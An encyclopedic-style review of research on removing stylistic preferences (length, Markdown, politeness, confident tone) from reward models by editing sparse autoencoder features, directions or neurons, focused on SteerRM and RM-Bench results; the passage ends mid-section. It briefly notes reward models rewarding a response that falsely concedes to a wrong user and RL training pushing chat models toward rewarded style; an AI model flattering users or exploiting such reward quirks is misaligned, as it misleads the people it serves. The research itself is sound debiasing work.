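# Removing stylistic preferences from reward models: sparse autoencoder features, steering directions and neuron edits

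## Reward models, their stylistic preferences and where they can be edited

A reward model is a language model modified to output a single score for how good a response to a prompt is. Developers of chat assistants use this score in place of human judgement because people cannot grade every response a model writes during training. The score should depend only on whether the response is correct, helpful and safe, but it often also depends on length, Markdown formatting and tone. Bold type, bullet points or a confident opening can raise or lower the score even when the content stays the same. These effects of style on the score are the model's stylistic preferences. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to remove them by editing the internals of a trained reward model instead of retraining it.

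### How a reward model gets its scores, and who uses them

Developers usually start from an existing language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with a reward head, a linear layer that outputs a single number. They then train the whole model on preference pairs. Each pair holds a prompt, a response that an annotator chose and a response that the annotator rejected. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, connects scores with choices. If two responses to the same prompt have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a person prefers response 1 is

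$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Only the difference counts, so a score of 4 means nothing until there is another score to set beside it.

Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, averaged over the pairs. The loss doesn't include the reason for each choice. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe how reward models come to prefer longer responses. Annotators are told to choose the more informative response, and informative responses tend to be longer, so length predicts the label. A model can therefore lower its loss by scoring longer responses higher, even when the extra words add no information.

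The simplest use of the finished model is to label preference pairs without annotators. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, had reward models score five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts. They took the highest-scoring response as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the dispreferred one, and trained chat models on the resulting pairs. Best-of-N selection needs no training at all: a chat model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chat model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the chat model to maximise

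$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x, y) - \beta \cdot \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \,\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response, the KL term measures how far the chat model $\pi$ has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement.

Labelling and best-of-N selection use only the order of the scores, so even a tiny stylistic bonus decides the outcome when two responses are close. Shinoda and colleagues give the example of two answers to why leaves change colour in autumn. One is long, has bold text, and invents an "autumn hormone"; the other is short, plain and true. FsfairX, a widely used open reward model, scores the false answer −3.0312 and the true one −3.0468. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap gives the false answer only a 50.4% probability of being preferred, yet a labelling run would record it as the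 better one. Reinforcement learning also searches for responses with higher rewards, so if bullet points raise the reward, training pushes the chat model towards using them.

### Measured preferences for format, length and tone

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) measures how much a response's format affects its reward when the content is held fixed. The reward model tested was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open model that ranked first on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when the paper was written. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy had three language models from different companies add or remove one attribute in sampled responses, with as few other changes as possible, and averaged the difference in reward between the two versions.

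On 512 prompts from a broad mixture, bold text raised the reward by 0.39 points, while lists had no measurable effect (0.02, with a margin of error of 0.14). On 64 prompts that asked for a how-to guide, bold text raised it by 1.04 points and lists by 2.30. If 2.30 points is taken as a typical gap, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 91% chance that a person would choose the version with the list. Emojis, exclamation marks and italics lowered the reward on both sets of prompts. On the broad set, they lowered it by 2.20, 1.02 and 0.60 points respectively.

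The stylistic preference to be removed has several parts. Some raise the reward and others lower it, and at least one appears only for some kinds of prompt. Not all of it is an error, since numbered steps plausibly do make a how-to guide better. Wang and colleagues count an attribute as a bias only if it raises the reward while a separate judge, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, tends to pick the version without it. Triple spaces between words met both conditions on prompts that asked for the assistant's opinion on political events.

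Reward models can be biased for or against length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a line of work that finds rewards correlated with length, independently of quality, from the first RLHF language models to today's. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where padding an answer does not change whether it is correct. Each problem had an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a concise correct one (171 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model without a length preference should pick the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often in both versions, but none of the five did. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but chose it at a high rate when it was padded. Several newer models penalized padding so heavily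 that a concise wrong answer could score higher than a verbose correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues interpret the result as an overcorrection. A method that only lowers the reward for longer answers would make these newer models worse.

The same paper also measures the effect of tone. When the correct answer opened with an expression of doubt ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think…"), accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%, and all five models scored incorrect answers higher when those answers expressed no doubt.

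### How RM-Bench separates style from correctness

Most of the editing work uses *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 1,327 prompts in mathematics, safety, code and chat, each with a correct and an incorrect response. Most of the responses come from one model, GPT-4o, so that a reward model cannot identify the correct response by recognising the stronger model. For chat, the team induced GPT-4o to insert factual errors into a correct response, and human annotators checked both versions. For code and mathematics, they sampled many responses and kept one that passed the tests or matched the known answer and one that failed.

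Each response then exists in three styles. GPT-4o's usual output, detailed and with Markdown, is the richest. GPT-4o also stripped the Markdown to make a detailed plain version, and summarised that version to make a concise one. Three styles of the correct response against three styles of the incorrect response give a grid of nine comparisons per prompt, and the benchmark averages accuracy over three parts of the grid:

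- Easy: the correct response has the richer style.
- Normal: both responses have the same style.
- Hard: the correct response has the plainer style.

To see what the splits measure, suppose that a reward is the sum of a content part $q$ and a style part $s$. The correct response then wins if

$$(q_{\text{correct}} - q_{\text{incorrect}}) + (s_{\text{correct}} - s_{\text{incorrect}}) > 0$$

In the Normal split, the second bracket is zero. If the reward model rewards richer style, the bracket helps the correct response in the Easy split and hurts it in the Hard split. If the model ignores style, the bracket is zero in every split, so all nine cells of the grid reduce to the same comparison of content and the three accuracies are equal.

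Results from three papers show how far real models are from that. The Tulu row comes from the unedited baselines in *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Two rows come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a series of reward models trained on 26 million curated preference pairs.

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
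| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 91.9 | 73.8 | 33.9 | 58.0 | Sun and colleagues |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 | Liu, Yao and colleagues |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 38.1 | Liu, Zeng and colleagues |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 10.5 | Liu, Zeng and colleagues |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | −11.9 | Liu, Yao and colleagues |

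A Hard accuracy below 50% means that style outweighs correctness more often than not. SOLAR, a chat model also scored on the benchmark, scores higher on Hard than on Easy, which is the pattern a penalty on rich style would produce. A higher Hard score alone therefore does not show that a preference for rich style is gone, because the preference may have reversed, which would lower the Easy score.

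The gap between the splits is also a poor measure of the size of the stylistic bonus. It reflects how often style changes which response scores higher, and if content creates large score differences, a model can reward style without changing many of these rankings. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the smallest positive gap in the table, yet it adds 2.30 points for a list in a how-to guide.

RM-Bench's construction is also flawed because a summary loses content as well as style. In the chat domain, the concise correct responses average 40 tokens (word pieces) and the detailed plain ones 351, and a summary may drop the step or fact that made a response right or wrong. Two of the three comparisons in each of the Hard and Easy splits involve a summary. Only the comparison between detailed plain text and detailed Markdown comes close to holding content fixed. Even a model that ignored style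 completely might therefore show some gap. In addition to RM-Bench, *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a test of 1,000 pairs of unrewritten responses from real human votes, in which people preferred the shorter or less heavily formatted response.

### Remedies that leave the internals alone

The oldest remedy is to retrain. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) lists preference data balanced for length, explicit length penalties during training, architectures with a separate output for length, and data augmentation that separates quality from style. Li and colleagues train a small second network to predict an attribute, such as relative length, from the reward model's last hidden states, and add a term to the reward model's training loss that grows as the attribute becomes easier to predict. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reweights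 the existing training pairs and retrains on them, and *RewardExplainer* (2026) fine-tunes on new data aimed at previously identified biases. All of these methods need training data and computing power, and a newly discovered bias requires more training. Other remedies correct the score after the model has produced it. A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount per character, $r' = r - \alpha \cdot \text{length}$; with $\alpha = 0.001$, the value Shinoda and colleagues use, a thousand extra characters lower the score by one point. Huang and colleagues (2024) proposed locally weighted regression (LWR), which does not assume that each extra character has the same effect. It treats each score as a debiased reward plus a bias that depends only on length, estimates that bias at each length from the scores of responses of similar length, and subtracts it. Both methods correct only for length. They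 also don't distinguish padding from substance, so where longer responses really are better, they subtract some of the quality too. In tests by Shinoda and colleagues, both raised accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard split but lowered it on the Easy split.

### Neurons, directions and dictionary features

An edit to a reward model's internals is meant to change how the model represents style before it combines style with everything else into one score. These models are transformers, which read text as a sequence of tokens and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a vector for each token, called the hidden state. The reward head reads only the last token's vector after the last layer. A neuron is one coordinate of the output of a component inside a layer, such as one unit of a feed-forward block. Shinoda and colleagues count 1,246,976 neurons in a two-billion-parameter reward model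 with 26 layers, and 2,232,320 in FsfairX, which has 32 layers.

A direction is a weighted combination of many coordinates, treated as one axis. If $d$ is a direction of length 1 and $h$ a hidden state, the dot product $d \cdot h$ tells how much of $d$ the state contains. Projection removes all of it:

$$h' = h - (d \cdot h)\, d$$

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding, subtracting or removing a direction while the model runs. It relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions. Fein and colleagues treat this hypothesis as a working approximation that is good for some biases and poor for others.

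An edit in an early layer passes through every later layer before it reaches the score, so its effect is hard to predict. The effect of an edit to the last hidden state $h$ can be calculated exactly. If $w$ is the weight vector of the reward head, projecting $d$ out of $h$ gives the score $w \cdot h' = w \cdot h - (d \cdot h)(w \cdot d)$. Projecting $d$ out of $w$ and leaving $h$ unchanged gives the same score.

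A model with two neurons shows how editing a neuron differs from editing a direction. Let style lie along $(1, 1)$ and content along $(1, -1)$. A response with style $s$ and content $c$ then has activations $(s + c,\; s - c)$, so each neuron's activation depends on both. If the reward head multiplies the first neuron by 1.5 and the second by −0.5, the reward is $s + 2c$, so content counts twice as much as style, but enough style can still outweigh it. The table compares four responses before any edit, with the first neuron held at 4, and with the direction $(1, 1)$ projected out.

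| Response | Style, content | Activations | Reward, no edit | Neuron 1 held at 4 | (1, 1) projected out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 1, 2 | (3, −1) | 5 | 6.5 | 4 |
| Incorrect, rich | 5, 1 | (6, 4) | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct, rich | 5, 2 | (7, 3) | 9 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Incorrect, plain | 1, 1 | (2, 0) | 3 | 6 | 2 |

Without an edit, the incorrect rich response beats the correct plain one, 7 to 5, which is a typical Hard-split failure. Holding neuron 1 fixed corrects that ranking (6.5 for the correct response against 4) but reverses the Easy one, so the incorrect plain response now beats the correct rich one, 6 to 4.5. This edit removes half of the style signal and half of the content signal and mixes what remains, which changes the reward's weight on content from 2 to 0.5 and its weight on style from 1 to −0.5. Holding neuron 2 fixed instead would do worse, since style and content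 would both have a weight of 1.5. Projecting out $(1, 1)$ reduces the style weight to zero and keeps the content weight at 2, so both correct responses score 4 and both incorrect ones score 2.

The example makes projection look better than it is, because its style and content directions are perpendicular. Real models seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so that each neuron takes part in several, which is called superposition. A space with two coordinates has room for only two perpendicular directions, and a third concept must overlap with at least one of the others. Suppose safety lies along $(1, 0)$ in the same toy model, where one unit of safety adds 1.5 to the reward. Projecting out the style direction $(1, 1)$ turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0.5, -0.5)$, and the unit now adds only 1, so removing style also removes a third of the reward for safety.

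A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to get the overlapping concepts apart again. It is a separate small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns the hidden state $h$ into a long list of activations $z$, most of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the state by adding up the dictionary's directions, each multiplied by its activation. An SAE feature is one entry of the dictionary, with its activation $z_j$ (how present it is) and its decoder direction $d_j$ (what it adds to the hidden state). Sun and colleagues give the training loss in its usual form:

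$$\mathcal{L} = \| h - \text{Dec}(z) \|^2 + \lambda \| z \|_1$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the activations, which penalizes using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. In a dictionary trained on the language model Llama 3.1, for instance, Sun and colleagues find a feature that is active on the double asterisks that mark bold text in Markdown.

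In the two-neuron model, a dictionary could hold all three directions, style, content and safety, each scaled to length 1. The state $(1, 0)$ can then be written as safety at activation 1, or as style and content at 0.71 each. Both rebuild the state perfectly, but the second term of the loss is smaller for the single feature, whose activation is 1, than for the pair, whose activations sum to 1.41. With the single feature in use, switching off the style feature leaves safety unchanged, which projection could not do.

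The same pressure can also make the encoder choose the wrong features. A response with one unit of style and one of content has the state $(2, 0)$, which incurs a smaller penalty when encoded as a large amount of safety than as the two concepts actually present. The style feature is then inactive, so switching it off removes nothing. Superposition works only when few of the overlapping concepts occur together, but good content and rich style often occur together in preference data. A real SAE also rebuilds its input imperfectly, so replacing a hidden state with the rebuilt version can shift the reward even if no feature is switched off.

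## The case for suppressing sparse autoencoder features

If a dictionary separates style from content, removing style from a reward model only requires finding the style features and switching them off. Sun and colleagues at Peking University released a method for doing this, SteerRM, in March 2026. It sets ten Markdown-related features to zero while the reward model scores a response, without changing the model's weights. They argue that the dictionary is essential, because subtracting the average difference between the hidden states for Markdown and plain text reduced the same models' accuracy to near chance.

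### Finding the features that respond to Markdown

The search starts from pairs of responses that differ only in their markup. Sun and colleagues had a language model write a question, answer it in Markdown, and then delete the Markdown symbols while keeping every word. One pair gives tips for a surprise birthday party, first with a heading, bullets and bold type, and then as plain lines of text. They generated 1,000 pairs, split evenly between code, mathematics, reasoning and general chat, and kept 125 from each domain after filtering. These 500 pairs hold content fixed much better than RM-Bench's summaries do.

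Sun and colleagues used SAEs that He, Shu and colleagues (2024) had already published in *Llama Scope*. These were trained for Llama-3.1-8B-Base, the language model from which the six main test models derive. There are 256 of them, covering all 32 layers at four positions per layer and in two sizes. SteerRM uses the larger SAEs, which have 131,072 features for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, at the end of each layer, where the input is the complete hidden state. SAEs for the output of the feed-forward block alone shifted the reward more erratically.

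These SAEs enforce sparsity differently from the loss with the $\lambda \|z\|_1$ penalty. During training, He and colleagues kept only the 50 strongest features for each token and set the rest to zero. After training, they replaced this rule with a threshold that leaves about 50 features active per token on average. With a threshold, a feature's activation depends only on the hidden state, not on how strong the other features are.

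For a response $y$ with $T$ tokens, SteerRM encodes the hidden state $h_t$ of every token and averages each feature's activation over the tokens:

$$\bar z_j(y) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} z_j(h_t)$$

For pair $i$, the difference that Markdown makes to feature $j$ is

$$\Delta_{ij} = \bar z_j(y_i^{\text{Markdown}}) - \bar z_j(y_i^{\text{plain}})$$

The feature's score is the size of its average difference, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across the 500 pairs:

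$$S_j = \frac{|\text{mean}_i\, \Delta_{ij}|}{\text{std}_i\, \Delta_{ij}}$$

Sun and colleagues call this the strength-stability criterion. Suppose a feature for bold type rises by 0.3 on average when a response has Markdown, with a standard deviation of 0.1, while a feature for tables rises by 1.0 with a standard deviation of 2.0. The bold feature scores 3 and the table feature 0.5, despite the table feature's larger average rise. The criterion therefore ranks markup that appears in nearly every formatted answer above markup that appears in only a few.

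SteerRM selects features using a score that does not take the reward into account. It would therefore select a feature that responds very reliably to Markdown even if that feature had no influence on the reward model's preferences.

SteerRM ranks the features of layers 0 to 9 together, about 1.3 million in all, and keeps the ten with the highest scores. When the reward model later scores a response, SteerRM intercepts the hidden state at each layer that contains one of the ten, encodes it, sets the chosen features to zero, and passes on what the decoder rebuilds from the rest:

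$$h' = b + \sum_{j \notin S} z_j d_j$$

Here $S$ is the set of chosen features and $b$ is a constant vector that the decoder always adds. The later layers process $h'$ instead of the original state.

The chosen features usually occupy three to five layers, and the edit adds 10–15% to the computation for scoring. Finding the features takes a few minutes on four A800 GPUs. By comparison, the reweighting method in *Patterning in Practice* took about 2,000 GPU-hours on newer B200 chips to compute its weights for one reward model, and then required a full retraining. This saving in computation is a large part of SteerRM's appeal, especially for a developer who keeps discovering new biases.

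### Why the search stops at layer 9

The SAEs were trained on the base language model, and reward-model training then changed the weights. To check whether the SAEs still worked on the reward model, Sun and colleagues ran conversations from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT logs, through Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. They compared the hidden states with their SAE reconstructions and measured how much reconstruction alone changed the final reward. The SAEs reconstructed the hidden states poorly above layer 9, so the team excluded those layers.

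He and colleagues had found a much wider range of usable layers in a different test. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model fine-tuned from the same base, their SAEs worked without significant degradation in every layer except the last. At layer 15, replacing the hidden states with reconstructions raised the next-word prediction loss by 0.162 in the base model and 0.090 in the chat model. They caution that the smaller increase does not mean the SAEs fit the chat model better, since predicting chat text may be less sensitive to reconstruction errors.

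SAE reconstruction error may harm reward scoring more than token prediction. A prediction loss is averaged over many tokens, whereas the reward head computes a single number from one final state. Reward training also moves the model further from the one the SAEs were trained on. Either difference could explain why the usable range shrinks from 31 layers to ten, but neither paper tests this.

The cut-off probably matters little for Markdown, because most of the highest-scoring features lie in layers 1 to 3. When Sun and colleagues repeated the ranking on four other Llama-based models, the top 100 features again came mostly from layers 0 to 3, and features found on Skywork-Reward also raised Hard accuracy in the other models. They interpret this as evidence that early layers encode format as a surface signal, which later layers then blend with meaning. But a search over ten layers can't rule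 out format features in later ones. The cut-off might matter more for a confident or evasive tone, which depends on what a sentence means and may not be recognisable so early.

### Results on RM-Bench

The table compares accuracy (%) before and after the edit, using Sun and colleagues' figures. The last column is calculated from the Easy and Hard columns.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | Easy minus Hard |
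|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 | 70.3 → 71.5 | 41.6 → 27.4 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2 | 87.8 → 81.1 | 73.4 → 71.2 | 47.5 → 54.9 | 69.5 → 69.1 | 40.3 → 26.2 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 83.9 → 78.3 | 73.7 → 73.0 | 53.7 → 61.0 | 70.5 → 70.8 | 30.2 → 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | 85.5 → 81.3 | 73.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 54.4 | 69.9 → 69.2 | 34.5 → 26.9 |
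| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 90.7 → 87.1 | 75.8 → 75.1 | 43.8 → 50.1 | 70.1 → 70.8 | 46.9 → 37.0 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 91.9 → 86.4 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 33.9 → 44.2 | 66.5 → 68.1 | 58.0 → 42.2 |

Hard accuracy rose in all six models, by an average of 7.3 points (range 3.4 to 10.3). Easy accuracy fell by an average of 5.1 points. A successful edit should lower Easy accuracy somewhat, because the unedited models' preference for rich style raised their Easy scores. The average gap between the two splits shrank from 41.9 points to 29.5, so about 70% of it remained after the edit.

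The method probably can't address part of the remainder. One of the three comparisons in the Hard split sets a concise correct response against a detailed incorrect one, both in plain text. Neither contains Markdown, so switching off Markdown features should leave that comparison almost unchanged. If the other two comparisons produced the whole gain, they improved by an average of about 11 points. Sun and colleagues report only the average over all three. Separate figures would show whether SteerRM leaves the length preference unchanged, as its design implies.

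Suppressing the features lowered Normal accuracy in every model, by 0.2 to 2.2 points and by 1.0 on average. Both responses in this split have the same style, so the drop can't come from removing a helpful shortcut. Suppression presumably removed some sensitivity to content as well. Accuracy on RM-Bench's safety prompts also fell in every model, by 0.8 points on average, while accuracy rose by 0.8 points on chat, 0.3 on mathematics and 1.3 on code. Sun and colleagues describe Normal and safety performance as largely stable, which is fair for losses this small.

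The agreement among the six models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the models are related. URM is a fine-tuned version of the Skywork model in the table, and QRM builds on a later version of it. The other three all come from the Allen Institute for AI. Sun and colleagues provide further evidence by repeating the procedure on a model with a different architecture. They used GRM-Gemma2-2B-sftreg, a smaller reward model built on Google's Gemma 2, with Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for that family. Hard accuracy rose from 39.1% to 44.8%, Easy fell from 87.6% to 83.3%, and Normal barely changed (68.2% to 68.1%).

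All of these figures come from RM-Bench. *Patterning in Practice* points out that Sun and colleagues report no results on RewardBench 2, a separate test of general answer quality. A model's RM-Bench average can improve while the model gets worse elsewhere. One of the reweighting schemes in *Patterning in Practice* gained 1.7 points on the RM-Bench average but lost 4.3 on RewardBench 2. SteerRM's average gain on RM-Bench is about half a point, so a comparable loss elsewhere could easily outweigh it.

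### A test with politeness

Markdown is easy to target because it consists of a few symbols. To test whether the same method works for tone, Sun and colleagues used the mathematics and code prompts of RM-Bench, where correctness can be judged objectively. They kept only the 757 pairs in which both responses were plain text, and sampled 200 of them. GPT-4.1 mini then added short polite phrases, such as "glad to help", to the incorrect response in each pair. To choose which features to suppress, they generated new pairs that differed only in politeness and ranked the features on those.

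The unedited Skywork model chose the correct response in 131 of the 200 original pairs (65.5%), but in only 122 (61.0%) when the courtesy was added. Setting the politeness features to zero raised the second figure to 132 (66.0%).

This result is promising, but the test was small, and Sun and colleagues do not report the edited model's score on the original pairs. If it scored 70% there, politeness would still be lowering its score by four points, and the recovery to 66.0% would reflect some unrelated improvement. If it scored 66%, the edit would have removed the effect completely. The test also covers only a few stock phrases that a language model inserted on instruction. A response that is confident throughout, or that flatters the user's opinion, would be a harder case.

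### How much depends on the choice of features

Sun and colleagues also varied the data SteerRM uses to select features. The table shows the effect on Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, in points relative to the unedited model. The overlap column shows how many of the ten features match the default selection.

| Source of the pairs | Overlap | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 synthetic | 3 of 10 | −8.1 | −4.6 | +0.8 | −3.9 |
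| 100 synthetic | 6 of 10 | −0.9 | +0.2 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| 500 synthetic (default) | 10 of 10 | −5.0 | −0.8 | +9.2 | +1.2 |
| 1,000 synthetic | 9 of 10 | −4.7 | −0.9 | +6.8 | +0.5 |
| 500 from RM-Bench | 7 of 10 | −6.9 | −0.5 | +13.2 | +2.0 |

They conclude that the method is sensitive mainly when pairs are very scarce, and that results are comparable to the default from 100 pairs onwards. The Hard column doesn't support this. The selection from 100 pairs shares six features with the default but gains only 1.4 points, compared with the default's 9.2. The selection from 1,000 pairs shares nine of its ten features with the default, yet gains only 6.8. A few features evidently account for most of the gain, and the strength-stability score can't identify them in advance because it ignores the reward. A natural refinement would be to rank the candidates by how much each one changes the reward on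 the same pairs.

In the row with 50 pairs, suppressing badly selected features lowers Easy and Normal accuracy and barely changes Hard accuracy, so it damages the model without making it less biased.

The largest gain, 13.2 points, comes from features that Sun and colleagues selected using Markdown and plain versions of RM-Bench's own responses. The selection did not use labels for which response is correct, but it did fit the features to the formatting of the benchmark's responses, so the score overstates the gain to expect on text the developer has not seen. A developer who has a sample of the responses to be scored could legitimately select features the same way. For other developers, the 9.2-point gain from synthetic pairs is the better estimate.

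Which features are suppressed matters more than how many, at least on this model. When Sun and colleagues varied the number from five to 50, Normal accuracy stayed between 74.0% and 74.9%, and the Easy and Hard accuracies moved closer together as the number grew. The average peaked at about 72.1% with 30 features, compared with 71.5% for the default ten. So the default was not tuned to the best benchmark score, and suppressing more features may improve the results somewhat.

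### The error that reconstruction adds

SteerRM makes two changes to a hidden state at once. It removes the chosen features, and it also replaces everything else in the state with the SAE's approximation of it. Because the decoder is a simple weighted sum, the two changes separate exactly. If $\hat h$ is the reconstruction with every feature left on, then

$$h' = h - (h - \hat h) - \sum_{j \in S} z_j d_j$$

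The last term is the intended edit. The term in brackets is the reconstruction error, which SteerRM discards even when none of the chosen features is active.

The discarded part is large enough to matter. Sun and colleagues found that reconstruction alone moved the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a shift of that size in the reward of one of two equally good responses would change its probability of winning from 50% to between 66% and 76%. They measured one SAE at a time, but SteerRM typically reconstructs the state at three to five layers in succession, so the errors may build up.

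Only differences in score matter, so the damage from reconstruction error depends on how differently it changes the two responses' scores. In the two-neuron model, the correct rich response had activations (7, 3) and a reward of 9, and its style contributed (5, 5) to the activations. Subtracting that contribution leaves (2, −2) and a reward of 4, the same as for the correct plain response. Suppose an SAE identifies the style contribution correctly but reconstructs the whole state as (6.8, 3.4). Subtracting style then leaves (1.8, −1.6) and a reward of 3.5. If the SAE reconstructs the plain response perfectly, that response still scores 4, so the edit has introduced a half-point preference for plain text between two answers with the same content.

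Purely random reconstruction error can't be the main explanation for SteerRM's gains on the Hard split. Random changes to the scores turn some comparisons into coin flips, which pulls every accuracy towards 50%. This can't fully explain the Skywork model's result, because its Hard accuracy rose from below 50% to 56.5%. The Tulu model's Hard accuracy stayed below 50%, rising from 33.9% to 44.2%, but random error would have had to turn about 64% of comparisons into coin flips to produce that rise. The same rate on the Normal split would have lowered the model's accuracy from 73.8% to about 59%, but it fell only to 73.6%.

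Systematic error is harder to exclude. An SAE describes each token with about 50 active features, so it has to leave something out, and it might leave out more of the formatting than of the content. Reconstruction alone would then reduce the preference for Markdown, but the reduction would look like an effect of suppressing features.

To control for the effect of reconstruction, one could pass the hidden states through the same SAEs with every feature left on and run RM-Bench again. Sun and colleagues report how much this changes the reward on WildChat, but their accuracy tables don't include this control. The closest substitute is to compare the two feature selections. Both involve reconstruction, but removing the features selected from 100 pairs gains 1.4 points on the Hard split, while removing those selected from 500 pairs gains 9.2. Most of the default gain therefore seems to come from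 which features SteerRM removes rather than from reconstruction. The comparison isn't conclusive, because SteerRM only reconstructs layers that contain a chosen feature, and the two selections may reconstruct different layers.

A different form of the edit would avoid the problem. It subtracts the chosen features from the original state and leaves the rest alone:

$$h'' = h - \sum_{j \in S} z_j d_j$$

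When none of the chosen features is active, $h''$ equals $h$ and the score doesn't change. The edit would also take less computation. With the threshold that He and colleagues use, a feature's activation can be computed without the others, so each token needs ten small calculations instead of a pass through the full dictionary. *BiasReducer* avoids reconstruction error differently, by using its SAE-style encoder only to find directions and then editing the reward head.

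However, subtraction could remove less style than SteerRM does. If the dictionary captures only part of a formatting signal, the rest is in the reconstruction error, which SteerRM discards and subtraction keeps. The missing control, reconstruction without suppression, would indicate which effect is larger. If reconstruction alone raises Hard accuracy, part of SteerRM's gain comes from discarding the error, and subtraction would lose that part. If reconstruction alone lowers Normal and safety accuracy, suppressing the features may do almost no harm itself, and subtracting them would do better than SteerRM's published results.

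## Sparse autoencoders trained on the reward model itself

SteerRM used a sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the reward model, and it became unreliable above layer 9, perhaps because reward training had changed the model. Training the autoencoder on the reward model's own activations could solve this problem. Several groups have done so, mostly to find out what a reward depends on or to make it harder to manipulate. Their experiments cover related preferences about wording, courtesy and self-praise, but not length or Markdown.

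### The first dictionaries

In 2023, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues trained SAEs on small language models tuned with RLHF. The reward came from a list of words that human annotators had rated from very negative to very positive, so there was no separate reward model to examine. The team wanted to know how well the tuned models had learned this reward. They picked the layers whose weights had changed most during tuning, trained two SAEs of different sizes on each, and kept the features that appeared in both. GPT-4 then described each feature based on film reviews that activated it. The team warn that using film reviews may have skewed the descriptions, since GPT-4 might not distinguish a feature for negative opinions from one for negative opinions of films.

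Their follow-up paper, *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, 2023), tested the descriptions by switching off the features that GPT-4 had labelled as relevant to the reward. The average reward of the models' completions fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and stayed at 1.43 in a third. These effects are small, so either the labels were poor or most of what the models had learned lay outside the labelled features.

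Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, examined an actual reward model, an open one with about seven billion parameters. They trained SAEs on six of its layers, with about 32,000 features each. To find the features that mattered, they took the 2,000 preference pairs with the largest reward differences and estimated how the reward would change if each feature were absent. The estimate, called attribution patching, uses the gradient of the reward $r$ with respect to the hidden state $h_t$ at each token:

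$$r_{\text{without } j} - r \;\approx\; -\sum_t z_{j,t}\; d_j \cdot \frac{\partial r}{\partial h_t}$$

A gradient estimates the effects of all features at once, whereas removing features individually would take a separate run for each. Riggs and Brinkmann removed only the 300 features with the largest estimates, one at a time, to measure their actual effects. SteerRM's selection score does not include this step.

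Several of the features concern tone. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a plain factual answer raised its reward, and so did telling the user "You're right. I'm wrong." when the user was wrong. One feature responded to "I don't know", and removing that feature raised the reward of one such response from 4.79 to 6.02. Another group of features lowered the reward for web addresses. A reader of the post found a likely cause in the training data, where "https://" appeared only in the rejected response in 940 pairs and only in the chosen one in 199.

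However, removing the features rarely closed the whole reward gap. Riggs and Brinkmann removed three features together for the concession to the user, but the reward was still higher than for the plain answer. For repeated text, they found a second feature that responded to the punctuation after the repetition. One apparent preference may therefore involve several features, and removing only the strongest will leave part of the preference in place.

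### Small changes that reverse a preference

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), an ICML paper from ETH Zürich, goes further and tries to repair the reward model. The team looked for small changes to a pair of responses that leave the better answer better but make the reward model prefer the worse one. They used two public datasets, taking 2,312 human-labelled pairs about harmless behaviour from Anthropic HH and questions with a true and a false answer from TruthfulQA. They kept only the pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly.

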